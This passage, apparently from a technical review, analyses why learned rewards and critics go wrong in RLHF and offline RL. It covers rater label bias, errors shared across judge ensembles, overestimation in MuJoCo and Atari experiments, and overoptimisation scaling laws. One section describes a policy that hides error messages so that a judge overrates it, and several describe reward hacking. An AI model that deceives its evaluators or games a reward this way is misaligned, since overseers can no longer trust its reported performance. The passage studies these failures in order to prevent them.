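*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) adapts pessimism to RLHF. It assumes that a response's true score is a weighted sum of d known features, which in practice might come from the last layers of a language model. Fitting the weights to human comparisons gives an estimate and a region around it that very probably contains the true weights. The pessimistic method rates each policy by the lowest average score that any weights in the region would give it, then selects the policy with the highest rating.

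The region is narrow in directions that many comparisons have tested and wide in the others. A policy that depends on an untested feature therefore receives a large penalty. With n comparisons, the loss is at most proportional to √(d/n) times a coefficient that measures how well the comparisons cover the features of the best policy.

In one problem with four responses, the policy that maximises the ordinary estimate loses at least 0.1 points on average at every sample size n, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The first policy can fail at every sample size only if some important comparison stays rare or absent as the data grow.

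Comparisons show only differences in score, so the estimator needs one adjustment that ordinary offline RL does not. Suppose two responses have the features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives information about the second weight but none about the first, so the comparison alone puts no useful lower bound on either response's absolute score. But the policy needs only the difference. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract a reference set of features before computing the penalty, and they recommend the features most common in the data. The penalty then measures how much worse a new response might be than a familiar one. They also argue that the KL penalty in RLHF has a similar effect, because it keeps the policy close to responses that the data cover.

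The guarantee allows judges' individual choices to be noisy but assumes that the probabilities of those choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true scores. The theorem therefore deals with sampling error and assumes that misfit and label bias are zero.

### Ten thousand hurried raters

Suppose answer A is correct and answer B is wrong but confident. Careful judges prefer A 70% of the time, while hurried raters, who do not check the facts, prefer B 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A scores about 0.85 points above B for the careful judges and about 0.20 points below B for the hurried raters, so the label bias on this pair is about 1.05 points.

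With 100 comparisons from hurried raters, we should expect B to win about 55, with a standard error of 5. An ordinary reward model will score B higher whenever B wins more than half, which happens about 82% of the time. The lower bound on B's win rate, two standard errors below 0.55, is about 0.45. Because this is less than one half, the data do not establish that B is better, and a pessimistic method would keep the reference policy's answer.

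With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error falls to 0.005 and the lower bound rises to about 0.54, so a pessimistic learner picks B. The learner switches to B at roughly 400 comparisons. A larger penalty of five standard errors would only delay the switch to about 2,500.

More data make the result worse in this example. With 100 labels, the uncertainty happened to protect the policy from the raters' mistake, and the extra labels removed that protection. The calculation would be the same if the numbers came from a drug trial in which drug B did better than drug A in 55% of matched pairs of patients, but B would then be the right choice.

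Labels from different people can help, though. If careful judges supply a share c of the labels, A wins a proportion 0.45 + 0.25c of the comparisons, which is more than half once c exceeds 20%. Just over 2,500 careful labels would outweigh 10,000 hurried ones. The label claim is true of wider data only when "wider" means a wider range of responses, not of judges.

### Mistakes that every judge makes

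Disagreement between reward models cannot reveal a shared error, one that they all make. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a preprint from August, prove this for any set of judges, whether people or models. Write judge j's score for response y as

s_j(y) = q(y) + b_j + e_j(y)

Here q is the true quality, b_j is judge j's general generosity on this prompt, and e_j is the remaining error, which averages zero over responses. Now choose any quantity h(y) that also averages zero over responses. Add it to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

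q′(y) = q(y) + h(y)

e′_j(y) = e_j(y) − h(y)

The two changes cancel, so every score s_j(y) stays the same. The difference between any two judges' errors also stays the same, because both errors change by h(y). The original and altered versions of true quality therefore fit all the scores equally well, and the scores alone cannot determine which is right.

For example, suppose three reward models give answer A scores of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, and give answer B scores of 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2. If the true qualities are 2 for A and 3 for B, no score is off by more than 0.2 points. Setting h to +1 for A and −1 for B changes the true qualities to 3 for A and 2 for B. All three models' scores are then about a point too low for A and about a point too high for B. The scores and the disagreement between models are the same in both cases, but the better answer is B in the first case and A in the second.

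This result shows that detecting large shared errors takes either outside evidence, such as a verified answer, or an assumption about how the judges go wrong. It does not show that such errors are common. The paper is a preprint, but that matters little for this point because anyone can check the algebra.

Afrin and Shihab also calculate how much of the error averaging can remove. Suppose each judge's error is c + u_j, where c is the shared part and u_j is the individual part, and all the parts are independent. If the individual parts have equal variance and the judges are equally generous, then for J judges

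error variance of the average score = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Disagreement here means the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. The table applies these formulas to two invented panels of five reward models.

| Panel | Var(c) | Var(u) | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar models | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.20 |
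| Varied models | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The similar models disagree a quarter as much, yet their average has more than four times the error variance. An uncertainty penalty based on disagreement would therefore be smaller for the panel with the larger errors. Adding more similar models would barely help, since the average of a hundred would still have an error variance of 1.0025.

These variances determine how much a policy can exploit the average score. If the errors are normally distributed and we pick the highest-scoring of a thousand equally good responses, the winner's score will be too high by about 3.3 points with the similar panel and about 1.6 with the varied panel. A shared error inflates the winner's score in this way only if it varies between responses to the same prompt.

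Outside evidence also has errors, and these can look like an error the models share. Suppose an expert's rating equals the true quality plus noise η. Measured against that rating, each model's apparent error is its real error minus the same η. If η has a variance of 0.5, the varied panel's shared variance appears to be 0.55, eleven times its real value.

Afrin and Shihab propose a second rating whose noise is independent of the first's. Multiplying the errors measured against one rating by the errors measured against the other averages out the noise. The two ratings should come from different sources, such as an automatic check of the answer and a separate judge, because two closely related language models may share mistakes.

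### Judges who see only part of what happened

A single person's choices are ambiguous in a similar way. *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) treats behaviour as the product of what people want and how they turn those wants into choices. A rater who picks a confident but wrong answer may want confident answers and choose well, or want correct answers and choose badly. Even an unlimited record of the rater's choices would fit both explanations.

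Armstrong and Mindermann also show that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Some absurd explanations, such as a person who reliably does the opposite of what they want, are about as simple as any that fit the choices. This formally supports Gao's doubt that regularisation would work when the simplest pattern in the data is a bad one. Solving the problem requires assumptions about how people choose, and these have to come from somewhere other than the choices.

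*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) examines judges who see only part of what happened. Suppose a language model installs software and the judge reads only the log. One policy succeeds 60% of the time and reports its failures, so the judge gives it an average score of 0.6. Another succeeds 50% of the time but hides every error message. If the judge believes that a clean log means a 90% chance of success, the second policy scores 0.9. With more labels, the reward model would only predict that 0.9 more precisely.

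Lang and colleagues prove that if a policy maximises the judge's impression but not the true reward, it must differ from the best policy in at least one of two ways. In deceptive inflation, the policy causes the judge to overestimate it more, as in the example. In overjustification, it sacrifices real performance to keep the judge from underestimating it, for instance by spending time on a needlessly detailed log.

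They also find that this kind of label bias can sometimes be corrected. If the designers know what the judge saw and how the judge forms beliefs, the judge's choices may determine the true rewards up to a constant. In other cases, several reward functions remain possible even with that knowledge.

### Critics that stay wrong

Wider data do not always correct a critic's errors. The two-state critic described earlier diverged despite unlimited data because of misfit. Replacing repeated backups with a more direct method can introduce an error that remains even when the critic can represent any values.

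The direct method chooses the critic Q that minimises the average squared gap between Q(s, a) and its target, r + γQ(s′, a′). Jiang and Xie explain why this gives the wrong answer when the next state is random. Suppose a treatment leads to recovery or relapse with equal probability, recovery earns 1 point, relapse earns 0, and there is no discounting. The correct values are 0.5 for the treatment, 1 for recovery and 0 for relapse. The value of the next state always differs from the treatment's value by 0.5, so the correct critic has a squared gap of 0.25 for every patient.

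A critic with values of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25 has a total squared gap of only 0.125 per patient. With unlimited records, the method selects this critic. It understates the difference between recovery and relapse by half, because making the two outcomes look more alike reduces the apparent error. The usual correction trains a second model to estimate the unavoidable spread in the targets, which brings back the need for completeness. Repeated backups avoid this problem because they hold the targets fixed while fitting the critic.

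The logged rewards can also be wrong, which would violate Jin and colleagues' compliance assumption. Suppose nurses tend to chart sedated patients as more stable than they are, which adds 0.1 points to the reward for each recorded day of sedation. Even with exact backups and unlimited data, the critic would overestimate the value of constant sedation by 0.1/(1−γ), or 10 points at γ = 0.99. In a one-step problem, the same recording error would add only 0.1 points. A long horizon therefore magnifies systematic reward errors, even if the critic introduces none of its own.

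### Reward models that stay wrong without label bias

A reward model can also keep errors that do not come from the judges, however much data it is trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) argues that standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and training. The argument assumes that the human reward is correct but that the reward model cannot represent it exactly. With unlimited data, training finds the best approximation for responses from the reference policy. Once optimisation changes the policy, that approximation is generally no longer the best one for the policy's responses.

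Suppose the true quality of a response is 2ℓ − ℓ², where ℓ is its length in hundreds of words, so quality peaks at 100 words. The reward model can learn only a straight line, and nearly all the reference policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 100 words. The best line rises by about one point per hundred words. It therefore rates a 300-word response about two points above a 100-word one, although the longer response is four points worse. More comparisons of short responses would not change the line.

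Ackermann and colleagues propose to refit the reward model as the policy changes, using the same comparisons with new weights. The weight of a comparison between y₁ and y₂ is

π(y₁ | x) π(y₂ | x) / [π_ref(y₁ | x) π_ref(y₂ | x)]

where π is the current policy. Comparisons of responses that the current policy often writes now count for more. If its responses are centred on 100 words, the new line is roughly flat and the policy has no incentive to make them longer.

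The weights can become enormous. In the earlier 500-token example, each response was 4 × 10¹⁰ times as likely under the new policy, so a comparison of two such responses would have a weight above 10²¹. The method's guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest weight. Flattening the weights makes the estimate more stable but introduces some bias. Ackermann and colleagues do not claim that the correction ensures the best policy.

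This error would disappear if the reward model could represent the human reward exactly and were trained on enough comparisons of every relevant kind. A more flexible reward model can therefore help, whereas a more flexible critic may violate Bellman completeness more severely. Neither a more flexible reward model nor more comparisons would correct the mistakes that raters make when they hurry.

With finite data, a small average error in the learned reward may not be enough to prevent a large loss. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that a sufficiently low average error guarantees a low loss for the optimised policy. But it also shows that, for any fixed error above zero, some realistic data distributions still allow a large loss.

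Suppose one response in a million is overrated by 100 points and the reward model scores all the others correctly. The average error is only 0.0001 points, so a test on ordinary responses would almost certainly miss the problem. A policy that maximises the score will write that response every time. If all the other responses score zero, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = 5 still writes it about 99.8% of the time. Low error on held-out comparisons is therefore weak evidence that the reward model scores an optimised policy's responses correctly, unless those comparisons include the responses that the policy has learned to write.

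## Experiments with critics in simulated environments

In a simulator, an experimenter can put a robot into a recorded state, make it take the recorded action, let the current policy finish the episode and add up the discounted rewards. The average over many such runs is the true value of the action, and subtracting it from the critic's prediction gives the overestimate.

Most of the experiments below use MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with simple robots such as Hopper (a single hopping leg) and HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner). An action sets the forces at the joints, so every state has infinitely many actions and no dataset can contain them all.

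### Failing on another agent's data

In 2019, Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a standard actor-critic algorithm, on three kinds of Hopper data, each with a million transitions:

- **Final buffer:** everything that another DDPG agent had recorded while learning, with a lot of random noise added to its actions to make the data varied.
- **Concurrent:** the records of a DDPG agent that was still learning. A second agent trained on the same records at the same time but never acted.
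- **Imitation:** the records of a fully trained expert.

The offline agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data in all three cases. The concurrent result is the most surprising, because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data. The offline agent still performed worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while those of the data-collecting agent were stable.

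A likely explanation is that live interaction corrects the acting agent's overestimates but not its twin's. The twin starts from different random weights, so it overrates different actions that neither agent tries. The same dataset can therefore cover one agent's choices well and another's badly, which means coverage depends on the policy as well as the data.

On the expert data, the agent soon switched to actions that the expert did not take, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. The estimates were unstable even on the varied data of the final buffer. A varied dataset can still contain few examples of the action that a policy favours in a given state.

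Fujimoto and colleagues then limited which actions the policy could choose. Their method, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), trains a network to propose ten actions similar to those in the data. BCQ can adjust each action by up to a small limit, Φ, and then picks the one with the highest critic value. It matched or outperformed the policy that had collected the data on every task, and its values stayed stable. When they raised Φ on the expert data, performance fell and the values became less stable. The critic used bootstrapping as before, so the damage came from letting actions stray further from the data.

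Ordinary DDPG also succeeded on two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, after only 5,000 steps of random actions. In such small problems, random actions cover most of what a policy might do.

In a further test relevant to uncertainty penalties, Fujimoto and colleagues trained ensembles of four and ten critics on the expert data and had the policy choose actions on which the critics agreed. If agreement reliably indicated familiar actions, the policy would have imitated the expert. The ensembles stabilised the value estimates, but neither kept the policy to the expert's actions, and both performed worse than BCQ.

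These experiments used a discount factor of 0.99 and varied the data but not the horizon. They are strong evidence that coverage matters, but they do not show how much less harm the same poor coverage would do in a one-step problem.

### More data and more coverage

In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019), Kumar, Tucker and colleagues tested whether a larger dataset would solve the problem. They trained soft actor-critic (SAC), another standard algorithm, on different amounts of expert data from HalfCheetah. The policies earned negative returns, while the critics predicted positive values so large that the graph shows their logarithms. More data did not remove the gap. Since overfitting normally shrinks as the dataset grows, Kumar and colleagues concluded that the problem had another cause.

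More data may not help if it doesn't cover more actions. Suppose a state has ten possible actions and the expert always takes the same one. A million visits to the state give a million examples of that action and none of the other nine. If the expert instead acts at random on 1% of visits, the same million visits give about 1,000 examples of each of the other actions.

Kumar and colleagues also trained an ordinary actor-critic algorithm on a million transitions from a random policy and on a million from a near-optimal one. It often did well on the random data but failed on the near-optimal data. The random policy took every action with equal probability, so the critic never had to evaluate an unfamiliar action. Near-optimal data contain few mistakes, so a critic trained on them has little evidence that other actions are bad.

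A critic trained on random data can remain stable but learn little about running. A robot that moves at random seldom gets far, so the data cover many actions but only the states that random movement reaches.

A policy can stay within the data's coverage without imitating the data. Kumar and colleagues proposed a method called BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), which allows any action that the data-collecting policy takes with reasonable probability, even an uncommon one. BEAR learned well from random, mediocre and near-optimal data, whereas BCQ did poorly on random data because it stayed too close to random behaviour. Replacing BEAR's constraint with a limit on KL divergence generally gave worse results on mediocre data, although it worked well on HalfCheetah. A KL limit restricts how often the policy may choose a rare action, even when the data contain enough examples to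 judge it.

In *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021) compared methods on two datasets from DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional games in which the player sees only part of the surroundings. One dataset came from a trained agent, and the other from the same agent with a quarter of its decisions replaced by random ones. Pure imitation did considerably worse on the noisy data, but of the five methods that trained a critic, three improved and two stayed about the same. They attribute this to the noisy data's better coverage.

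Extra data of the same kind do help when they include rare actions. Gulcehre and colleagues trained double DQN, a deep-learning version of double Q-learning, on progressively smaller subsets of a dataset for nine Atari games, and the critic overestimated more as the subsets shrank. Subsampling probably removed most of the examples of rare actions, whereas more records from a consistent expert would add few such examples. In DeepMind Lab, even 300 million transitions did not seem to be enough, which Gulcehre and colleagues attributed to the variety of the games and the player's limited view.

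This supports the part of the label claim about critics, if "wider" means wider coverage of the actions the policy might take. The number of records is a poor substitute for that coverage.

### One step of policy improvement

The nearest these studies come to a controlled removal of compounding is one-step offline RL. It first trains a critic to predict the value of the policy that collected the data, using the target

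Q(s, a) ← r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that actually followed in the records. This target contains no maximum and no action missing from the data. Once the critic is trained, the method improves the policy against it once and stops.

In the earlier example of ten equally good actions, if the data contained all ten equally often, the overestimate would stay below 0.2 points instead of growing to 15.2. The policy would still pick the action with the highest estimate, but the targets would no longer depend on that choice.

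*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) compared a single round of critic training and policy improvement with two ways of repeating the process. The multi-step version trains a new critic for each improved policy, always on the same data, and then improves the policy again. The iterative version, which most offline RL methods use, alternates small updates to the critic and the policy. All three versions penalised the policy for departing from the one that collected the data.

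The table shows results on D4RL, a public collection of offline RL datasets. Scores run from about 0 for a random policy to about 100 for an expert. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and "medium-expert" data combine medium data with data from an expert.

| Data | One-step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Walker2d, medium | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
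| Hopper, medium | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 110.9 | 76.3 | 108.2 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| Walker2d, random | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Hopper, random | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

The one-step version clearly outperformed the iterative version on all the medium data, scoring 83.3 against 54.2 on Hopper. It was also less sensitive to the strength of the penalty, while the iterative version often began to learn and then collapsed unless the penalty was strong.

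Iterative methods did better than one-step methods on the random data for HalfCheetah and Hopper. The difference was larger in published results for other iterative methods, the best of which scored 35.4 on the random HalfCheetah data, against 6.9 for the best one-step method. A random policy's values give little information about good behaviour, so a single improvement step achieves little, and the data's broad coverage of actions makes further steps less risky. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues mixed medium trajectories into the random HalfCheetah data, the one-step method overtook the iterative one after surprisingly few were added.

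Goo and Niekum (2021), in *You Only Evaluate Once*, also found that training the critic only once was competitive on part of D4RL, although their method was more complicated. They suggested it as a baseline that iterative methods should beat.

### Old errors and fresh data

One-step methods could do better because their critic evaluates a policy that the data cover well and because they can't exploit the same errors repeatedly. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried to separate these two effects using the medium HalfCheetah data.

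In one experiment, policies were saved at many points during iterative training, and a new critic was trained from scratch for each one on held-out data from the same data-collecting policy. The new critics' squared errors generally increased as the saved policies moved away from the data. Poor coverage was therefore harmful even when the policy had never been optimised against that critic.

A test for bias ran each policy three times from each of 1,000 recorded state-action pairs. The critics used in training had become biased upwards, but the new critics did not show the same overestimation. Coverage and horizon were the same, so the bias must have come from repeatedly optimising the policy against errors in one dataset.

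If a policy has exploited a reward model's random errors, a second reward model trained on fresh comparisons should likewise not share them. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the critics' bias came from the backups and how much from selection, which also affects RLHF.

A small grid world shows how repeated policy improvement can go wrong. One state gives a reward of 1, and many others give random rewards that average −0.5. The dataset has only 100 trajectories of 100 steps, so a few bad states look good by chance. The first improved policy was the best. Later policies moved towards these states because each new critic used the same misleading rewards and spread them to neighbouring states. With data that covered the noisy states better but carried information from the good state less well, repeated improvement did far better than a single step.

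Gulcehre and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Atari. Their method, behaviour value estimation (BVE), trains a one-step critic and picks the highest-valued action only at deployment. BVE's median score was similar to double DQN's on the full dataset, but on small subsets BVE scored considerably higher and overestimated values much less. Repeated maximisation in the backups was therefore mainly a problem when coverage was poor. Double DQN is designed to reduce the bias from taking a maximum, yet it still overestimated severely on the small subsets, which suggests that extrapolation error was the larger cause of the overestimation.

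The best method in the Atari study combined BVE with a penalty that ranks recorded actions from successful episodes above the alternatives. This penalty improved scores more than the switch to a one-step critic did, so the combined method's success does not isolate the effect of compounding.

One-step methods still bootstrap, because their targets include the critic's prediction for the next recorded action. Gulcehre and colleagues also tried training the critic without bootstrapping, using the total reward that followed each recorded action, but this performed poorly on Atari. The total from a single episode depends on everything that happened after the action, whereas a bootstrapped target can combine information from many episodes that pass through similar states.

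Bootstrapping from recorded actions worked well in these experiments. Problems arose when the targets used actions that the policy had chosen for their high estimates and that the data covered poorly. The claim that bootstrapping compounds errors should therefore be limited to targets of this second kind.

### Shortening the horizon

A more direct test of the horizon would reduce the number of backups between a decision and its consequences. One common way is to use n recorded rewards in each target before turning to the critic:

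r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ · max over a′ of Q(sₙ, a′)

An error in the critic's estimate for state sₙ now enters the target multiplied by γⁿ. If n is 10 and γ is 0.99, γⁿ is about 0.904, and the bias in the ten-action example levels off at about 1.5 points instead of 15.2. This assumes the fitting errors stay the same size, although a sum of ten recorded rewards is usually noisier than a single reward. The rewards also reflect what the old policy did, so a good action may look bad if the old policy followed it with nine poor ones.

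*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) argues that shortening the horizon is what lets RL scale. Its test problems include steering a simulated humanoid through a giant maze, where an early decision may lead to a reward only much later. If the argument is right, the horizon is itself an obstacle, and more data alone will not be enough for long tasks.

Even a large improvement from longer targets would not show that the horizon was the cause. An ordinary target uses an action chosen by the policy after every recorded step, while a ten-step target uses one only every ten steps. Using ten-step targets therefore reduces the compounding of errors, but it also keeps more of each target within the data. A cleaner experiment would vary the length of the task while keeping the policy's actions equally well covered by the data.

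### Exploiting a critic that no longer changes

A policy can perform badly even when bootstrapping has not corrupted the critic. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Park and colleagues for the point that the rule for turning a critic into a policy can matter a great deal even if the critic's training stays the same. In that case, value learning may not be the main bottleneck.

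Choi and colleagues trained a critic with implicit Q-learning (IQL), whose targets contain only recorded actions, so the new policy has no influence on the critic. They then derived policies from the critic either by maximising its score directly, with a penalty for departing from the data, or by imitating recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high values.

At one setting on expert data from Hopper and HalfCheetah, direct maximisation failed while weighted imitation kept high returns. When Choi and colleagues added further rounds of improvement to the imitation policy, it collapsed too. The comparison does not rank the two rules fairly, because they let the policy move by different amounts at the same nominal setting. But since the policy was optimising a fixed learned score, as it does with a reward model in RLHF, the collapse cannot have come from the policy's choices feeding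 back into the critic's targets.

In another experiment, Choi and colleagues used different policies for the backups and for acting in the simulator. They started from TD3+BC, an actor-critic method in which one coefficient controls how far the policy may move from the recorded actions. They replaced its single policy with a chain of four, each using a quarter of the coefficient and taking the previous policy as its reference. Only the first policy supplied actions for the backups, and only the last acted in the simulator.

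The table shows average scores over nine D4RL datasets, with four training runs per setting.

| Total coefficient | Single policy | Chain of four |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| Above 1.5 and up to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| Above 10 and up to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 |

In the middle range, the last policy in the chain scored about nine points more than the first, so the first must have averaged about 71. That is 29 points more than the single policy, although the two differed only in the coefficient. Most of the improvement apparently came from using more cautious actions in the backups, and the rest from moving further once the critic was no longer affected. Choi and colleagues found that the first policy stayed closer to the recorded actions than the single policy, but they did not establish that its critic was more accurate.

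### Rewards that are correct by construction

None of these experiments can reveal a bad reward, because the critic is trained and checked against the same simulator reward. If HalfCheetah's reward mistakenly included a bonus for sliding on its back, an accurate critic's predictions and the measured returns would both include it, so the experimenter would find no overestimate. The grid world does contain misleading rewards, but unlike label bias, their errors are random and average out over repeated visits.

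## Experiments with a model standing in for human judges

A simulator can measure how good a robot's action was, but there is no equivalent for a language model's answers, and paying people to judge enough of them would be expensive. In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues therefore used a gold reward model for both the labels and the measure of true quality.

### A gold model and its proxies

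The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained language models on human feedback. A GPT-3 model wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model always marked the response it scored higher as the preferred one. Gao and colleagues kept a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-N, and scored its responses with the gold model.

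The gold model is deliberately larger than the proxies. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which tested ensembles in the same setting, the size difference imitates how human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

One prompt was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of ten responses, a proxy with 12 million parameters gave the highest score to "A sponge". Out of 1,000, it gave the highest score to a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. From the first response to the second, the proxy's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for a single prompt are erratic, so the curves below average over many prompts.

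### The fitted curves

With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the proxy's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues measured the movement as

d = √KL(π ‖ π_init)

where π is the optimised policy and π_init is the policy before optimisation. Let R(d) be the average gold score, shifted so that the initial policy scores zero. These formulas fitted the results:

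best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

PPO: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β have different values for each method and can vary with the proxy. This β is not the KL penalty's coefficient. A larger α makes the gold score climb faster at first, and a larger β makes it turn down sooner. The PPO formula fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 for N = 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000, where the KL divergence is about 10. The formula predicted the new results accurately, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to the old ones.

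Setting the slope to zero shows where each curve peaks. For best-of-N, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls back to zero at d = α/β. Since KL divergence is d², the gain disappears at four times the KL divergence of the peak. For PPO, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

The two methods can't be compared at equal KL divergence, because PPO's divergence is far larger for the same amount of optimisation. If we plot the gold score against the proxy score instead, the methods look much more alike, although PPO reaches a somewhat higher peak gold score.

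Gao and colleagues link α and β to different errors. The proxy's score grows roughly in proportion to d, and if α is smaller than the slope of that growth, the difference may come from selecting for random noise. They attribute β, which makes the gold score fall, mostly to extrapolation error. When a reader of the forum post doubted that the effects separate so neatly, Leo Gao replied that simple noise can be separated out but that the rest is "a bit blurry".

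The PPO formula also fits results from methods that have no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train the policy directly on a dataset of comparisons, making preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. The policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The PPO formula fit these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, though a quadratic in d did about as well. Because the formula fits such different kinds of training, we cannot use its fit to identify which error caused the decline.

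### Larger proxies and more comparisons

With 90,000 comparisons and a policy of 1.2 billion parameters, the gold score rose further before falling when the proxy was larger. For PPO, α was nearly the same for every proxy, and only β fell as the proxies grew. Because β appears in an exponent, a small change in it can move the peak a long way. If α is 1, lowering β from 1/2 to 1/3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to one of 55 and raises the peak gold score from 1.4 to 2.5. Gao and colleagues also tried a policy of 6 billion parameters. It started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

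More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Using four times as many different comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times did not change it.

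*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for best-of-N with 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. Overoptimisation was more visible when there was less data or when the experimenters added random noise to 25% of the labels.

Which responses the comparisons cover also matters, just as data coverage matters for critics. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) repeated the whole process for four rounds. In each round, a gold model with 7 billion parameters compared responses from the latest policy, a new proxy learned from these labels, and PPO optimised a policy against the proxy. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth, it stayed positive, even when the proxy learned only from the newest comparisons, which were no more numerous than those in the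 first round.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. The improvement levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained.

Gao and colleagues had used their PPO formula to predict the benefit of repeated rounds. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k and the constants stay the same, the total gain is

d(α − β log d + β log k)

This is βd log k more than one round gives. The α term does not change, so fresh labels would not remove the loss from selecting for noise. Wolf and colleagues did not test this formula directly, because their best method restarted every round from the initial policy. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover after overoptimising.

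### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues left the KL penalty out of most of their PPO runs. When they tried penalties of several strengths, stronger ones made training settle closer to the starting policy, but the gold score at a given distance was the same as without a penalty. Stopping an unpenalised run early would have worked just as well. The penalised policy also had a higher proxy score at the same distance, so the gap between the two scores was wider.

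They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. Leo Gao was less confident in it than in the paper's other results because, although it appeared in other environments, it did not appear with some other settings.

Later evidence suggests that the KL penalty can do more than early stopping. Lambert writes that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL divergence, though training may take more steps to reach that divergence. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained policies with and without a tuned KL penalty, using early stopping for both. At 3 billion parameters, the penalised policy beat reference answers 52.8% of the time, against 44.2% for the unpenalised one. The penalty also helped at two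 smaller sizes. If it worked only as early stopping, it should have added little here. But the judge was another language model, and the comparison was between finished policies, which may have moved different distances from the initial policy.

In a separate experiment with a gold model, the same team regularly reset the penalty's reference policy to the current policy. This reached higher gold scores than any fixed penalty strength they tried, so the path a policy takes during training can matter as well as the distance it moves. Distance is also only a rough guide to where a proxy is reliable. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), KL penalties failed at smaller distances than a method that tracks which responses the data support.

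### How far a set of comparisons can take a policy

The 2022 experiments did not produce a clean formula for the effect of data size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

√min{log M, K}

Their argument starts from a large pool of possible responses, whose gold scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. Whoever collects the comparisons does not know the scores in advance. The policy receives the comparisons and then picks a suitable response.

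1. The KL budget limits how selective the policy can be. The initial policy knows nothing about the scores, so on average it gets an average response. Choosing the best of N responses uses a KL divergence of roughly log N, and the best of many normal draws is about σ√(2 log N) above average. Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy with a budget of K can gain more than σ√(2K).
2. The comparisons limit which responses the policy knows anything about. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The expected score of any other response is simply the average, so the policy cannot do better than choose the best of the responses it knows. This limits the gain to σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).
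3. Both limits apply, so the lower one determines the most that a policy can gain.
4. A policy can get close to this limit. If the comparisons pit about √(2M) responses against each other in every possible pair, they reveal the full order, and the policy can choose the best suitable one. Since log √M is half of log M, the gain for large M and K is within a factor of about √2 of the limit.

Noisy labels lead to the same formula, because ranking responses by their share of wins works almost as well when there are many comparisons.

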